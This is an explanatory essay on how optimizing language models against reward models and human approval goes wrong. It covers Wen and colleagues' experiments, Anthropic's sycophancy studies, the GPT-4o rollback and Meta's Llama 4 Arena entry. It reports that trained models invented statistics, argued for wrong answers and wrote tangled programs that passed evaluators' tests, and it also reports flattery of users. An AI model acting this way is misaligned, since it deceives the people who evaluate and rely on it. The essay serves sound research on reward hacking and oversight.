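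The outputs of an over-optimized policy show that the reward model failed while people's own judgement still worked. One author had summarized his post by saying that he was 28, lived in San Jose and wanted to learn gymnastics. The policy's summary began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby" and included a complaint about a "policy" that the author's summary never mentions. Its summaries of posts about a broken fridge, a roommate's rent and a long search for work followed nearly the same template, with strings of question marks, the phrase "negatively effecting" and a closing plea for help. People can reject such text without expertise or extra time.

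Later reward models in the same project had milder flaws of this kind. The larger model, with 6.7 billion parameters, scored a post's title written twice above the title written once 42% of the time. On a forum for embarrassing stories, where people do not ask for advice, the smaller model usually scored a summary higher with "What should I do?" added at the end. Both models also tended to give higher scores to longer summaries. When one labeller had improved a summary by shortening it, other people preferred the improved version about 76% of the time, while the larger model scored it higher less than two thirds of the time.

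The labellers also judged summaries chosen by best-of-n sampling, with up to 2,048 draws, or about 6.6 nats. The researchers compared choosing summaries with their reward models to choosing them with ROUGE, an older score based on word overlap. With ROUGE, labellers' preference peaked after fewer draws and at a much lower level. ROUGE agreed with labellers on about 57% of comparisons between summaries from a model trained without human feedback. Agreement fell to about 50%, no better than guessing, for summaries from a model trained with human feedback.

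All these comparisons use people's preferences as the standard, so the experiment tests the reward model and cannot detect the labellers' own mistakes. The researchers had reason to worry about such mistakes because, in an earlier project, labellers had favoured summaries that mostly copied text from the source. The resulting model wrote summaries that the labellers rated highly but the researchers considered fairly poor. For the new project, the researchers trained the labellers, answered their questions in a chat room and monitored their decisions. Labellers then agreed with researchers on 77% of comparisons, while researchers agreed with one another on 73%.

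A labeller can easily read a whole Reddit post and check a two-line summary against it, so labellers' preferences probably followed quality closely in this task. The human-rated curve is therefore good evidence that reward-model error grows under optimization, but it is weak evidence about tasks that raters cannot check so easily.

### A robot hand that fooled its raters

A much simpler case shows rater error almost in isolation. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a system that learned from people who watched pairs of short video clips and chose the one closer to the goal. The robotic hand mentioned earlier learned from this feedback to move between the camera and the object it was supposed to grasp.

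The raters saw the scene from one camera angle, from which a hand in front of an object can look just like a hand around it. A reward model that gave the trick a high score was predicting their approval correctly. More comparisons from the same angle would only have confirmed the mistake. The researchers fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped the raters judge depth and didn't require a better model of what they liked.

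The robot is an anecdote about one trained system, with no figures on how often the trick worked or when in training it appeared.

### Answers and programs that misled their evaluators

Wen and colleagues tested whether the same thing happens with language models, using people's ratings and an independent check of correctness. Besides the programming task described earlier, they used questions about passages averaging about 5,000 tokens. Each question had one right answer and one tempting wrong one, and three to five people without a time limit had settled which was right. A Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters chose an answer and argued for it in writing. Thirty-five evaluators, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students, then had three minutes to decide which answer was correct, with access to the passage.

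The researchers trained this model against two reward models. The general one had learned from users of Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two chatbots' answers. The task-specific one had learned from people who had judged answers and arguments of this type without a time limit. In each of the three set-ups, the evaluators judged outputs from before and after RLHF for 250 questions. They did not know which model had produced an output, and nobody saw the same question twice.

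| | Questions, general reward model | Questions, task-specific reward model | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval | +9.4 points | +6.0 points | +14.3 points |
| Evaluators' error rate | 40.8% → 48.2% | 42.9% → 58.5% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs that evaluators accepted | 46.7% → 70.2% | 41.0% → 65.1% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three. The last row covers only questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it got wrong cannot explain the increase.

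A short calculation shows where the extra approval went. Evaluators make an error when they approve a wrong output or reject a right one. If correctness stays constant, then

change in wrong outputs approved = (change in approval + change in error rate)/2
change in right outputs approved = (change in approval − change in error rate)/2

where both changes on the left are shares of all outputs. For programming, the share of outputs that were wrong but approved grew by about 14.4 points, and the share that were right and approved did not grow at all. With the general reward model for questions, the figures are 8.4 points and 1.0 point. With the task-specific one, wrong approved answers grew by 10.8 points while right approved answers shrank by 4.8. Each point by which correctness did rise would move half a point from the wrong outputs to the right ones, which hardly alters the picture. Nearly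 all the apparent improvement consisted of mistakes that people had started to accept.

The evaluators were just as careful with the trained model's outputs. On the questions, they used the full three minutes before and after training. On the programs, they spent slightly longer on the trained model's outputs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. The error rate rose for 71% of evaluators with the task-specific reward model, 76% with the general one and 90% in programming, so the increase did not come from a few gullible people. The statistical support is weakest for programming, which had only ten students and a p-value of 0.049.

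### How the trained models misled people

Before training, the question-answering model already invented evidence for wrong answers, but the evidence was often irrelevant or absurd, and the model sometimes switched from defending one answer to defending the other in the same argument. After training, it invented more plausible evidence, chose passages from the text that seemed to support its answer and argued consistently for one side. In one case, it invented economic statistics to support a wrong answer about open-access publishing, and an evaluator cited those statistics as the reason for agreeing.

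The change in the programs closely fits extremal Goodhart. Students usually looked for familiar mistakes and ran a few simple tests. That worked on the original model's programs, because a wrong program typically failed the first test a student tried. After training, wrong programs could pass all three to five of a student's tests, even though those tests were not part of the model's training. The programs also became harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled control flow. For one problem, the original model's wrong program passed 58.1% of the full set of automatic tests, and a student found the missing condition by reading the code. The trained model's program passed only 32.6%, but it was so hard to follow that the student wrote three tests instead, and it passed them all.

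The students judged programs the same way throughout, but passing a few simple tests was no longer good evidence that a program worked. Training had moved the programs outside the students' familiar range.

The question-answering results are harder to interpret this way. Even before training, evaluators were wrong on more than 40% of questions with two possible answers, where guessing would be wrong on 50%. They had only three minutes for a passage of 5,000 tokens, so their approval followed correctness only loosely from the start. After the model was trained with the task-specific reward model, they did worse than chance. Some of these errors came from evaluators who said they were unsure, which the researchers counted as rejecting the answer. More time might well have reduced the effect, but the experiment did not vary the time limit. Wen and colleagues respond that the people who rate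 chatbots in practice are often anonymous and untrained, and may spend about a minute on a comparison.

### What happened with a better reward

Training on any reward might have made wrong answers more convincing, perhaps because RLHF makes text more fluent. Wen and colleagues tested this by training the models again with correctness as the reward. People then evaluated outputs for 160 of the 250 questions.

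With the new rewards, correctness improved, while approval rose only slightly or fell. Acceptance of wrong outputs increased far less than under the original rewards. In programming, evaluators also became more confident and better calibrated. Both experiments used the same algorithm, so the flawed original rewards are the most likely cause of the misleading outputs.

The comparison is easier to interpret for programs than for questions. The new reward for questions did not depend on the argument, so it did not train the model to write a good one. The model's arguments were generally unconvincing and left many evaluators unsure. Part of the reduction in misleading answers therefore came from less persuasive writing in general, which would also make a right answer harder to recognize.

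Neither experiment measures reward-model error and rater error separately, because the original rewards inherited people's errors. But the people who evaluated the final outputs had not supplied the training reward for the questions, yet they still approved wrong answers more often. The model had found weaknesses shared by the reward models and a new group of people. Training the task-specific reward model on judgements made without a time limit did not prevent this, though the evaluators who were then misled did have a time limit.

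### Why the researchers call the effect unintended

In earlier experiments, researchers had made language models misleading on purpose by instructing them to deceive people, training them on deliberately harmful examples or giving them a reward designed to be easy to exploit. Wen and colleagues tested whether ordinary training would have the same result, using standard methods and prompts that did not ask for persuasion or deceit. They call the outcome "U-Sophistry", where the U stands for "unintended by the developers". The term does not imply that the model had intentions of its own.

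Unintended errors may also be harder to detect automatically. Wen and colleagues adapted a method that uses a model's internal activations to detect faulty programs. It had been almost perfect on programs from a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write faulty code, but it did little better than guessing on programs from Wen and colleagues' model.

The label fits the programming experiment less well. The researchers had studied how students check programs and copied the weak point of the students' method into the reward. They did not intend the model to write misleading programs, but this flaw rewarded such programs. The objection does not apply to the question-answering results, because both reward models came from real human judgements, and acceptance of wrong answers rose by more than 20 points under each.

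The experiment measured correctness only before and after RLHF. Correctness may have stayed level throughout, or it may have risen during training and fallen back by the end. The two measurements also cannot show whether more training would have widened the approval gap. The results support the finding that the gap grew in three set-ups, with no clear fall in quality in any of them.

### Agreement with the user

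Raters also tend to like agreement. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) defines sycophancy as the tendency to endorse a user's false belief when the prompt signals that belief. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in 2025 for this sort of fault. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues looked for the origin of sycophancy in human preferences and measured how it changed with optimization.

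"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" analysed 15,000 comparisons from a public Anthropic dataset. GPT-4 described how the two answers in each pair differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and agreement with the user's views. A regression on these features predicted people's choices with 71.3% accuracy, about as well as a reward model with 52 billion parameters. Other things being equal, people tended to prefer answers that matched the user's views, but they also tended to prefer truthful ones. No single feature changed the probability of an answer being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points, so raters' error in favouring agreement was small among ordinary answers.

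Sharma and colleagues then gave crowd-workers a harder test, with 266 common misconceptions. For each one, five people without internet access compared an answer that corrected the misconception and explained why it was wrong with one that convincingly endorsed it. The researchers had chosen each endorsing answer as the best of 4,096 draws according to a reward model (about 7.3 nats of selection). People usually preferred the truthful answer, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder to recognize as false. The reward model behind Anthropic's Claude 2 preferred the false answer for 45% of the hardest misconceptions. When the truthful answer gave a correction without an explanation, this reward model preferred the false answer for 95% of all the misconceptions.

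This experiment used human judges and measured results against the truth, but it tested only one level of optimization. Wen and colleagues point out that the false answers came from a model that the researchers had told to agree with the user. The result therefore measures how well people resist a strongly optimized falsehood, not how often ordinary training would produce one.

### Why more selection can reduce sycophancy

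Sharma and colleagues used automatic scoring instead of people to study the effect of optimization strength. They sampled up to 32 answers from an earlier Claude model and picked the one that the Claude 2 reward model scored highest among 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32. As the number of answers to choose from grew, the selected answers less often adopted a wrong answer the user had suggested or repeated a user's mistake about who had written a poem. During the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2, however, the poem mistakes became more common, and so did feedback that flattered or criticized a text to match the user's opinion of it. Some sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began, so human preferences cannot be its only source.

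*Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* (2024) reports a similar split for a different reward model, Starling-RM. Best-of-n sampling from OpenChat-3.5 clearly reduced sycophancy as n increased, but a model trained against Starling-RM was marginally more sycophantic than OpenChat-3.5. One explanation the paper offers is that Starling-RM may have picked up less of people's bias because it learned from synthetic comparisons. Another is that truthfulness competes with agreement in the preference data and may be the stronger signal.

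A simple model can illustrate that competition. Suppose half of a model's answers endorse a user's false belief. A rater adds 0.3 points for agreement and deducts 0.5 for falsehood, and the scores for the answers' other merits follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The table gives the share of these sycophantic answers among those that best-of-32 sampling selects. All the numbers are illustrative.

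| Rater | Sycophantic answers after best-of-32 |
|---|---|
| Penalizes falsehood, indifferent to agreement | 26% |
| Penalizes falsehood, likes agreement | 40% |
| Cannot recognize the falsehood, likes agreement | 65% |

In the middle row, selection reduces sycophancy from 50% to 40% even though the rater rewards it. Without the rater's taste for agreement, it would have fallen to 26%. In the last row, the same taste makes sycophancy more common, because the rater no longer notices anything wrong with the false answers. Whether an error grows with optimization therefore depends on both whether people can detect it and how much they like what comes with it.

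The experiments of Sharma and colleagues are consistent with the middle row. They made a less sycophantic version of the Claude 2 reward model by adding a request for truthful answers to the conversation it scored, and this version consistently selected fewer sycophantic answers than the original. The gap between the original and a perfect rater was larger. On the hardest misconceptions, they drew 4,096 answers from a model instructed to agree with the user. A perfect rater that always preferred truth would still have selected a sycophantic answer for about 25% of these misconceptions, because none of the answers drawn was truthful. The Claude 2 reward model selected one for about 75%. So for roughly half of the hardest misconceptions, a truthful answer was available but the reward model scored a false one higher. The results still improved on the starting point, so a comparison with that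 alone would miss this loss.

### The curve that is still missing

Each of these experiments lacks something needed to plot rater error against optimization strength.

| Experiment | Who judged the outputs | Yardstick | Levels of optimization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Gold reward model | Gold score | Many |
| Stiennon and colleagues | People | Preference over a reference summary | Several |
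| Robot hand | People | Whether the robot really held the object | One reported case |
| Wen and colleagues | People | Correctness | Two, before and after |
| Sharma and colleagues, misconceptions | People | Truth | One |
| Sharma and colleagues, best-of-n | Automatic scoring | Sycophancy | Six |

The obvious experiment would combine the designs of Stiennon and colleagues and Wen and colleagues. People would rate outputs from several stages of training on a task with known answers, without knowing which stage each output came from. If approval and correctness both fell after some point, the reward model would be at fault. If approval kept rising while correctness stayed level or fell, the raters' judgement would be failing too. Varying the time limit would show how much of the raters' error comes from haste.

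The time human evaluation takes is a serious obstacle. Wen and colleagues needed 150 hours of it for just two points in training in each of three set-ups. Detecting small differences between neighbouring stages of training would require even more ratings.

Without that curve, the available results suggest that what fails depends on the task. On short summaries, which people could check in full, strong optimization eventually produced text that they disliked. On programs and long passages, which they could not check in the time they had, it produced wrong outputs that they liked better. Developers who read a few garbled summaries would notice the first problem, but Wen and colleagues warn that spot checks may miss the second, because developers can make the same mistakes as the raters. Testing models on people before release will therefore tend to remove the effects of reward-model error but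 leave those of rater error.

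## Two released systems tuned on user approval

In April 2025, OpenAI and Meta each gave the public access to a system that people rated highly for the wrong reasons. OpenAI had to withdraw an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Meta took second place on a public leaderboard with a version of its Llama 4 Maverick model that it never released. In both cases, the ratings came from ordinary users rather than a gold model standing in for them.

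### What changed in GPT-4o

OpenAI started rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. By Sunday the company could see the problem in its monitoring of early use. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on Tuesday, reports that about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

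This behaviour goes beyond endorsing a false belief. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* on the case defines sycophancy more broadly, as a model exploiting its evaluators' quirks to look better without improving.

OpenAI trains such updates with reinforcement learning on several reward signals at once. Some measure whether an answer is correct, helpful or safe, and others measure whether users like it. The proxy is the weighted combination of these signals. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and also changed the model's memory of past conversations and its training data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. The company's early assessment was that together they had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

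OpenAI's two accounts differ slightly on whether the thumbs signal was new. In the first, OpenAI blames too much attention to short-term feedback and says it already used thumbs ratings to shape its models. In the second, it calls the thumbs signal an addition. Both can be true if the new signal supplemented an older use of the same data, but neither account gives any weights, so outsiders can't tell how large the change was.

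### Why the tests missed it

OpenAI's offline tests in areas such as mathematics, coding and personality generally looked good, as did a trial in which a small share of users received the new model. Some expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, though they were more worried about its tone than about sycophancy. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, even though people at the company had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o for some time. OpenAI released the model because users in the trial liked it, despite the testers' concerns, and later called this the wrong decision.

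The user trial was a weak check because it relied on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, which largely measure the same user approval that training had just raised. A model trained partly on thumbs ratings should do well on them whether or not it gives better advice. The testers' unease was less precise, but it was the only evidence that did not depend on users' approval.

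Users also rate an answer soon after reading it. Someone who asks whether to quit a job can judge at once whether the reply is encouraging, but may need months to find out whether it was good advice. OpenAI has promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, which addresses this delay. But long-term satisfaction is still a form of approval, and it will be a better guide only where people eventually learn how the advice turned out.

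### The weights and the optimizer

In this update, the developers first reweighted the reward signals, which changed what counted as a high score. A gradient optimizer then moved the model towards high scores under the new weights. A small example with made-up numbers shows the two steps separately.

Suppose that one answer in ten flatters the user before training. The primary signal deducts 1 point for flattery, user feedback adds 3, and the answers are otherwise equal. With 80% of the weight on the primary signal, flattery costs 0.2 points overall:

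0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 3 = −0.2

Flattery earns 0.2 points when 70% of the weight is on it. The table shows the share of flattering answers when optimization weights each answer by exp(β × reward), the method Aouad and colleagues used to imitate reinforcement learning.

| Weight on the primary signal (illustrative) | Before training | Moderate optimization (β = 10) | Strong optimization (β = 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
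| 80% | 10% | 1.5% | 0.2% |
| 70% | 10% | 45% | 86% |

The weights determine whether optimization makes the model more or less sycophantic, and the strength of the optimization determines by how much. Under the old weights, more training would have made the model less sycophantic. After a modest change in the weights, the same amount of training makes it more sycophantic.

Extremal Goodhart explains only part of what happened with GPT-4o. It fits the thumbs signal reasonably well. OpenAI says that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but that observation came from conversations with less sycophantic models, and reinforcement learning could then have produced flattery of a kind and degree that users had rarely rated. However, the experiments on sycophancy found that raters already liked agreement in ordinary answers. Giving more weight to a signal with a known bias can therefore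 do damage even when the outputs are familiar.

The users' questions had also changed. OpenAI writes that people had begun to rely on ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had seen much less of a year earlier. Ratings that work well for coding questions may be a poor guide for personal advice, so users, rather than the optimizer, may have caused part of the move outside the familiar range.

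### The Llama 4 entry in Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena has visitors vote between pairs of anonymous models and turns the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a standard method for ranking players from match results. A model with a 100-point lead over another wins about 64% of the decided votes between them, and a model with a 10-point lead wins about 51%.

When Meta launched Llama 4 in April 2025, it advertised an LMArena score of 1417 for an "experimental chat version" of Maverick. Only Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked higher, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. Users who tried the public version found it noticeably less expressive. In a statement that the software developer Willison (2025) reproduced on his blog, LMArena said Meta should have made clearer that the entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". heise online's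 *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that the rules did not expressly forbid customized entries and that Meta had labelled this one as experimental.

Later that month, Patel said in an interview with Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, that the released Maverick ranked 35th. Zuckerberg replied, in a passage Willison quotes, that tuning a version that could reach the top had been "relatively easy", and that the released model had no such tuning.

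LMArena published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's contests. Its answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). To find out how much such features matter, LMArena uses a method that Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, describe. They add style to the ranking formula as if it were a competitor with a strength of its own:

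log odds that A beats B = (strength of A − strength of B) + γ × (difference in style)

For length, the difference is (length of A − length of B)/(length of A + length of B), so 20 extra words count for much more in a 40-word answer than in a 520-word one. The method estimates γ and the models' strengths together from the votes. A model that wins mainly by writing more therefore gets a lower strength estimate, because the style term accounts for its wins.

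With this correction, the experimental Maverick fell from second place to fifth, The Decoder reports. It also dropped when Chen, Chiang and colleagues added tone and emoji to the list of style features in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* Length had by far the largest effect in their analysis, with a coefficient of 0.238, while no other feature's coefficient exceeded 0.043 in absolute value. Emoji had almost no effect of their own, although they were among the most conspicuous features of Meta's entry. Tone mattered more than emoji, with very positive answers beating neutral ones 64% of the time.

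Measured style therefore explains only a few of the more than thirty places between the experimental and released versions. The rest of the gap could come from style that the correction does not measure, such as humour, or from better answers. The correction may also remove too much. Li and colleagues acknowledge that longer answers may be better in substance, for instance when they explain their reasoning, and adjusting for length then removes credit they deserve. Without an independent check of both versions' answers, nobody can tell how much of Meta's high score reflected quality.

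### Choosing the best of many variants

A developer can also climb the leaderboard without tuning a model on votes, by testing many variants and publishing the one that scores highest. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) attributed 27 private models on Chatbot Arena to Meta in the month before Llama 4 came out, and 10 to Google between January and March. They identified the makers by asking the models who made them, so some attributions may be wrong. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the same leaderboard.

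Publishing the highest-scoring of n variants is best-of-n sampling applied to whole models. By the best-of-n formula, choosing one of 27 variants adds at most 2.3 nats to the distance a randomly chosen variant has already moved from its starting point. This is less than choosing one of 64 answers to a single prompt would add. The training that produced the variants may have moved them much further than the selection did.

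Selecting between models also favours different flaws from selecting between answers. A single answer can win because it cites an impressive source that nobody checks. A model's score averages thousands of votes on different prompts, so an occasional lucky answer hardly affects it. A variant gains much only from a trait that most of its answers share, such as accuracy, length or a warm tone.

The score of each variant then has three parts:

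score = quality + style that voters overrate + luck in the votes

Singh and colleagues tested how much luck affects scores by entering the same model, Aya-Vision-8B, twice under different names. The two copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. They also entered two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B, which scored 1059 and 1097. The margins of error overlap in both pairs, so even the 38-point difference may be partly luck.

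These margins were roughly 20 points either way for the identical copies. If they are 95% intervals, the best of 27 identical models would score about 20 points too high on average. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* gives a smaller figure of about 11 points after 50 variants with 3,000 votes. Either amount can change a model's rank where scores are close, but neither could lift a model from 35th to second if those places are much more than 20 points apart.

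The larger gains in "The Leaderboard Illusion" come from a simulation, and the paper reports them inconsistently, as about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another. LMArena objects that the result depends on how much the researchers assumed the variants' scores would vary. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note, adds that the simulation mixes luck with real differences between variants, and that a leaderboard is partly meant to help developers find their best model.

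That defence holds for luck and quality, but it leaves out style. New votes on the winner remove the effect of luck from its score, but not the effect of overrated style if the new voters have the same tastes. In the following illustration, 27 variants differ in quality, overrated style and luck, which are independent and normally distributed with standard deviations of 15, 15 and 10 points.

| Part of the winner's lead over the average variant (illustrative) | When chosen | After many fresh votes |
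|---|---|---|
| Quality | 19 | 19 |
| Style that voters overrate | 19 | 19 |
| Luck | 9 | 0 |
| Total | 47 | 38 |

The remaining lead of 38 points is stable and would persist however many new people voted, but users benefit from only half of it. That September, LMArena (2025) adopted a policy of marking a newly released model's score as preliminary until enough fresh votes arrive, if earlier votes came from private testing. This addresses the part of a lead that comes from luck. On the stable part, The Decoder quotes LMArena as saying that helping models optimize for millions of people's preferences is "a positive thing", which is true to the extent that those preferences follow quality.

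In this illustration the winner is still better than the average variant, as expected under regressional Goodhart. Picking one of the 27 variants would make the product worse only if those with the most appealing style tended to be worse in substance, or if their training had already pushed style far enough to do harm.

### How hard each developer pushed

Singh and colleagues came close to varying how strongly a model is tuned for the Arena. They trained three copies of a 7-billion-parameter model for the same number of steps, with 0%, 30% or 70% of the training data taken from Arena contests. They then compared the three models with a Llama 3.1 model on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from the site, and on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge.

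| Share of Arena data | Win rate on ArenaHard | Accuracy on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate on ArenaHard more than doubled, while MMLU scores fell slightly, with no steady trend. LMArena objects that a language model judged the ArenaHard answers, so the experiment is weak evidence about human votes. The models also learned by imitating the data rather than by pursuing a score, and MMLU does not measure the quality of the answers people would have read. The experiment varied the mix of data at a fixed amount of training, which differs from optimizing one proxy harder.

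Neither OpenAI nor Meta has published even that much about its system. OpenAI compared an old model with a new one after changing several things at once, and it has not reported approval and sycophancy at successive stages of training. Meta's two versions of Maverick each have a rank, but there is no figure for how far the tuning moved one version from the other. The GPT-4o update does show, outside the laboratory, that a system can win users' approval in a trial and still be worse in its developer's later judgement. But only one step of optimization is on record for each system, so it is impossible to tell whether further training would have made matters worse or changed little.

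## Whether training does more damage than sampling

OpenAI changed GPT-4o by training it, while part of Meta's score on Chatbot Arena may have come from choosing among finished variants. Researchers disagree about whether that difference matters. Some think only the strength of optimization matters, so sampling and training do the same harm when they optimize the proxy equally strongly. Others think training can damage quality in ways that choosing among a model's existing outputs cannot. The answer depends partly on how optimization strength is measured.

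### The same proxies, optimized both ways

In 2022, Gao and colleagues used reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling to optimize the same proxies. Reinforcement learning took far more KL divergence to produce the same rise in gold score, and the same fall. Comparing the two at equal KL divergence would therefore make training look safer only because it had optimized the proxy less.

The two methods look much more alike when the gold score is plotted against the proxy score. At first, a trained model needed a higher proxy score than best-of-n to reach the same gold score. Later it overtook best-of-n and peaked at a higher gold score, although training could also continue well past that peak.

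Gao and colleagues conclude that KL divergence is a poor scale for comparing different methods. Some changes to a model, such as a habit of writing "begin" instead of "start", increase KL divergence without affecting either score. Other changes add very little KL divergence but greatly alter the model's behaviour. The scale works better for comparisons within a single method.

If scores follow a bell curve, the best of 1,000 draws scores on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, with a KL divergence of 5.9 nats. Raising the average score by x standard deviations requires at least x²/2 nats, which is 5.2 nats here, so sampling is already close to the minimum. Aminian and colleagues cite earlier work in which best-of-n often achieved better win rates for its KL divergence than reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. Any KL divergence from training beyond the minimum comes from changes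 that the higher score did not require.

### What a KL penalty does in theory and in practice

Developers often train a model to maximize its average score minus a penalty:

average score − β × KL divergence from the original model

Here β is the weight of the penalty, so a larger β means weaker optimization. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the best possible solution. Adding the condition that all probabilities sum to 1, and setting the derivative for each output to zero, gives

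score − β × (log(new probability/original probability) + 1) + constant = 0

and therefore

new probability ∝ original probability × exp(score/β)

The ideal trained model thus keeps the original model's preferences and multiplies each output's probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its score.

Gao and colleagues tried penalties of different sizes on a policy and a reward model with 1.2 billion parameters each. As the theory predicts, a penalty raised the proxy score at a given KL divergence, but it did not measurably improve the gold score, which depended only on how far the policy had moved. The penalty made training settle at a smaller KL divergence, much as stopping early would have. Because it also widened the gap between proxy and gold scores, they turned it off in all their other experiments.

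They warn that this result may be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, the settings of the training algorithm. They also could not explain why PPO's built-in restraint on each step seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit penalty. The finding is a reason to doubt that a penalty works better than stopping training at the right time, but it comes from one set-up.

### The argument about filtering

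Buck (2022) argued in *Trying to disambiguate different questions about whether RLHF is “good”*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, that RLHF seemed no worse than prompting a model or filtering its outputs by score, as best-of-n does.

A commenter who posts as davidad disagreed with Buck. He argued that raters approve of impressive made-up answers more than of "I don't know". In training text, passages that look well reasoned also tend to be more coherent and more consistent with other sources, and a model that imitates this text inherits some of that correlation. Training on approval rewards only the appearance of good reasoning and may break the correlation, while filtering chooses among outputs in which it still holds. Davidad classed this danger as causal Goodhart, because training intervenes in the process that produces the answers.

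In the replies to Buck, Sam Marks, working with Eric Neyman and Drake Thomas, proposed a simple model in which a language model blends three components with weights that sum to 1. One component optimizes for both truth and persuasiveness, one only for truth and one only for persuasiveness. Suppose, for illustration, that their outputs average 1, 1 and 1.5, each with a standard deviation of 1, and that the weights start out equal.

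| | Persuasiveness | Truth |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| Best of 8 by persuasiveness | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Model trained for persuasiveness | 1.5 | 0 |

Filtering improves truth because one component contributes to both truth and persuasiveness. Training shifts all the weight to the most persuasive component, which contributes nothing to truth. If that component had averaged 0.9 instead of 1.5, training would have shifted all the weight to the one that contributes to both, and truth would have risen to 1.

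Paul Christiano objected that the trained model in this example can adjust only three weights, so it cannot reproduce the distribution that filtering would give. He argued that, with a KL penalty, only a limit of this sort could produce such a mismatch. Marks himself doubted that the example explained the failures seen in practice, because extremal Goodhart also affects best-of-n, where the example predicts no trouble.

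Erik Jenner put the concern more generally. Suppose that approval and quality follow a joint bell curve with a correlation of 0.8. The best of 1,000 outputs by approval is 3.24 standard deviations above average in approval and 2.59 in quality. Training could instead raise approval by the same amount without improving quality. A KL penalty discourages this, because the original model rarely wrote outputs with such high approval and only average quality. Raising approval alone produces a KL divergence of 14.6 nats, compared with 5.2 for raising both in their usual proportion. The penalty therefore helps preserve the correlation to some extent, if β is large enough.

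Rohin Shah expected extremal Goodhart to be a bigger problem for filtering than for training, because training can raise the score by changing how the model produces answers, whereas filtering can only sample more and more extreme outputs. Jenner suspected that filtering seems safe mainly because people never filter hard enough to match a trained model's scores. Another commenter, LawrenceC, noted that reinforcement learning regularly finds sentences more than 30 nats from what the original model would write. Sampling would need about 10 trillion draws per answer to go that far, and he saw no clear reason to think the result would be safe.

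Davidad did not expect extremal Goodhart to matter much for either method. He thought some of the answers that people approve of most would also be as useful as possible. But he accepted that others would be useless, so much depends on which ones the optimizer finds. Jenner replied that people might rate simple answers highest because they feel more confident judging them, and that the simplest answers might tend to be false.

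Buck cited the similar curves of proxy against gold score as evidence that training and best-of-n sampling fail in similar ways. Davidad replied that he was concerned about a different gap, the one between a user's thumbs-up and the verdict of a research group with unlimited time. His objection is sound, since a gold reward model cannot reveal that gap. The sycophancy experiments on Claude 2 give a weak hint that he is right, because one kind of mistake became rarer under best-of-n sampling but more common during training. However, the sampling stopped at 32 draws and used an earlier model.

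### One overrated sentence among a million

Buck argued that a KL-penalized model should cause no more causal Goodhart problems than best-of-n. LawrenceC agreed only if the proxy makes no huge upward errors. In LawrenceC's example, a model is equally likely to write each of a million ordinary sentences, with scores spread evenly between 0 and 100, and one bad sentence that the proxy mistakenly scores at 100,000.

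If an operator keeps only sentences that score above 99, about 10,000 ordinary sentences and the bad one remain. The bad sentence therefore appears about once in 10,000 outputs, and the ordinary ones average 99.5.

Under the KL-penalized optimum, the bad sentence has a weight of exp(100,000/β), while the million ordinary ones together have a weight of only slightly more than a million. The bad sentence stays below half of all outputs only if

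β > 100,000/log(1,000,000) ≈ 7,200

At that β, the best ordinary sentence is only 1.4% more likely than the worst, so training has hardly improved the ordinary output.

| β | Share of outputs that are the bad sentence | Average score of the ordinary outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2.1% | 50.1 |
| 7,235 | 50% | 50.1 |
| 5,000 | 99.8% | 50.2 |
| 0.5 | practically all | 99.5 |

No value of β gives both good ordinary sentences and few bad ones. The KL penalty is too weak because always writing the bad sentence produces a divergence of only 13.8 nats, however large the error in its score.

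The example also shows why the amount of damage can differ at the same KL divergence. Filtering at a score of 99 produces a divergence of 4.6 nats. A model with the highest average score possible at that divergence would write the bad sentence 38% of the time.

The filter does better because it ignores how far a score exceeds the threshold. Best-of-n sampling has the same advantage, since it uses only the order of the scores. If the developers capped all scores at 100, the difference between training and sampling would largely disappear. Training with β = 0.5 would then produce the bad sentence once in 5,000 outputs, as often as best-of-200, and the ordinary sentences would average 99.5 under both methods.

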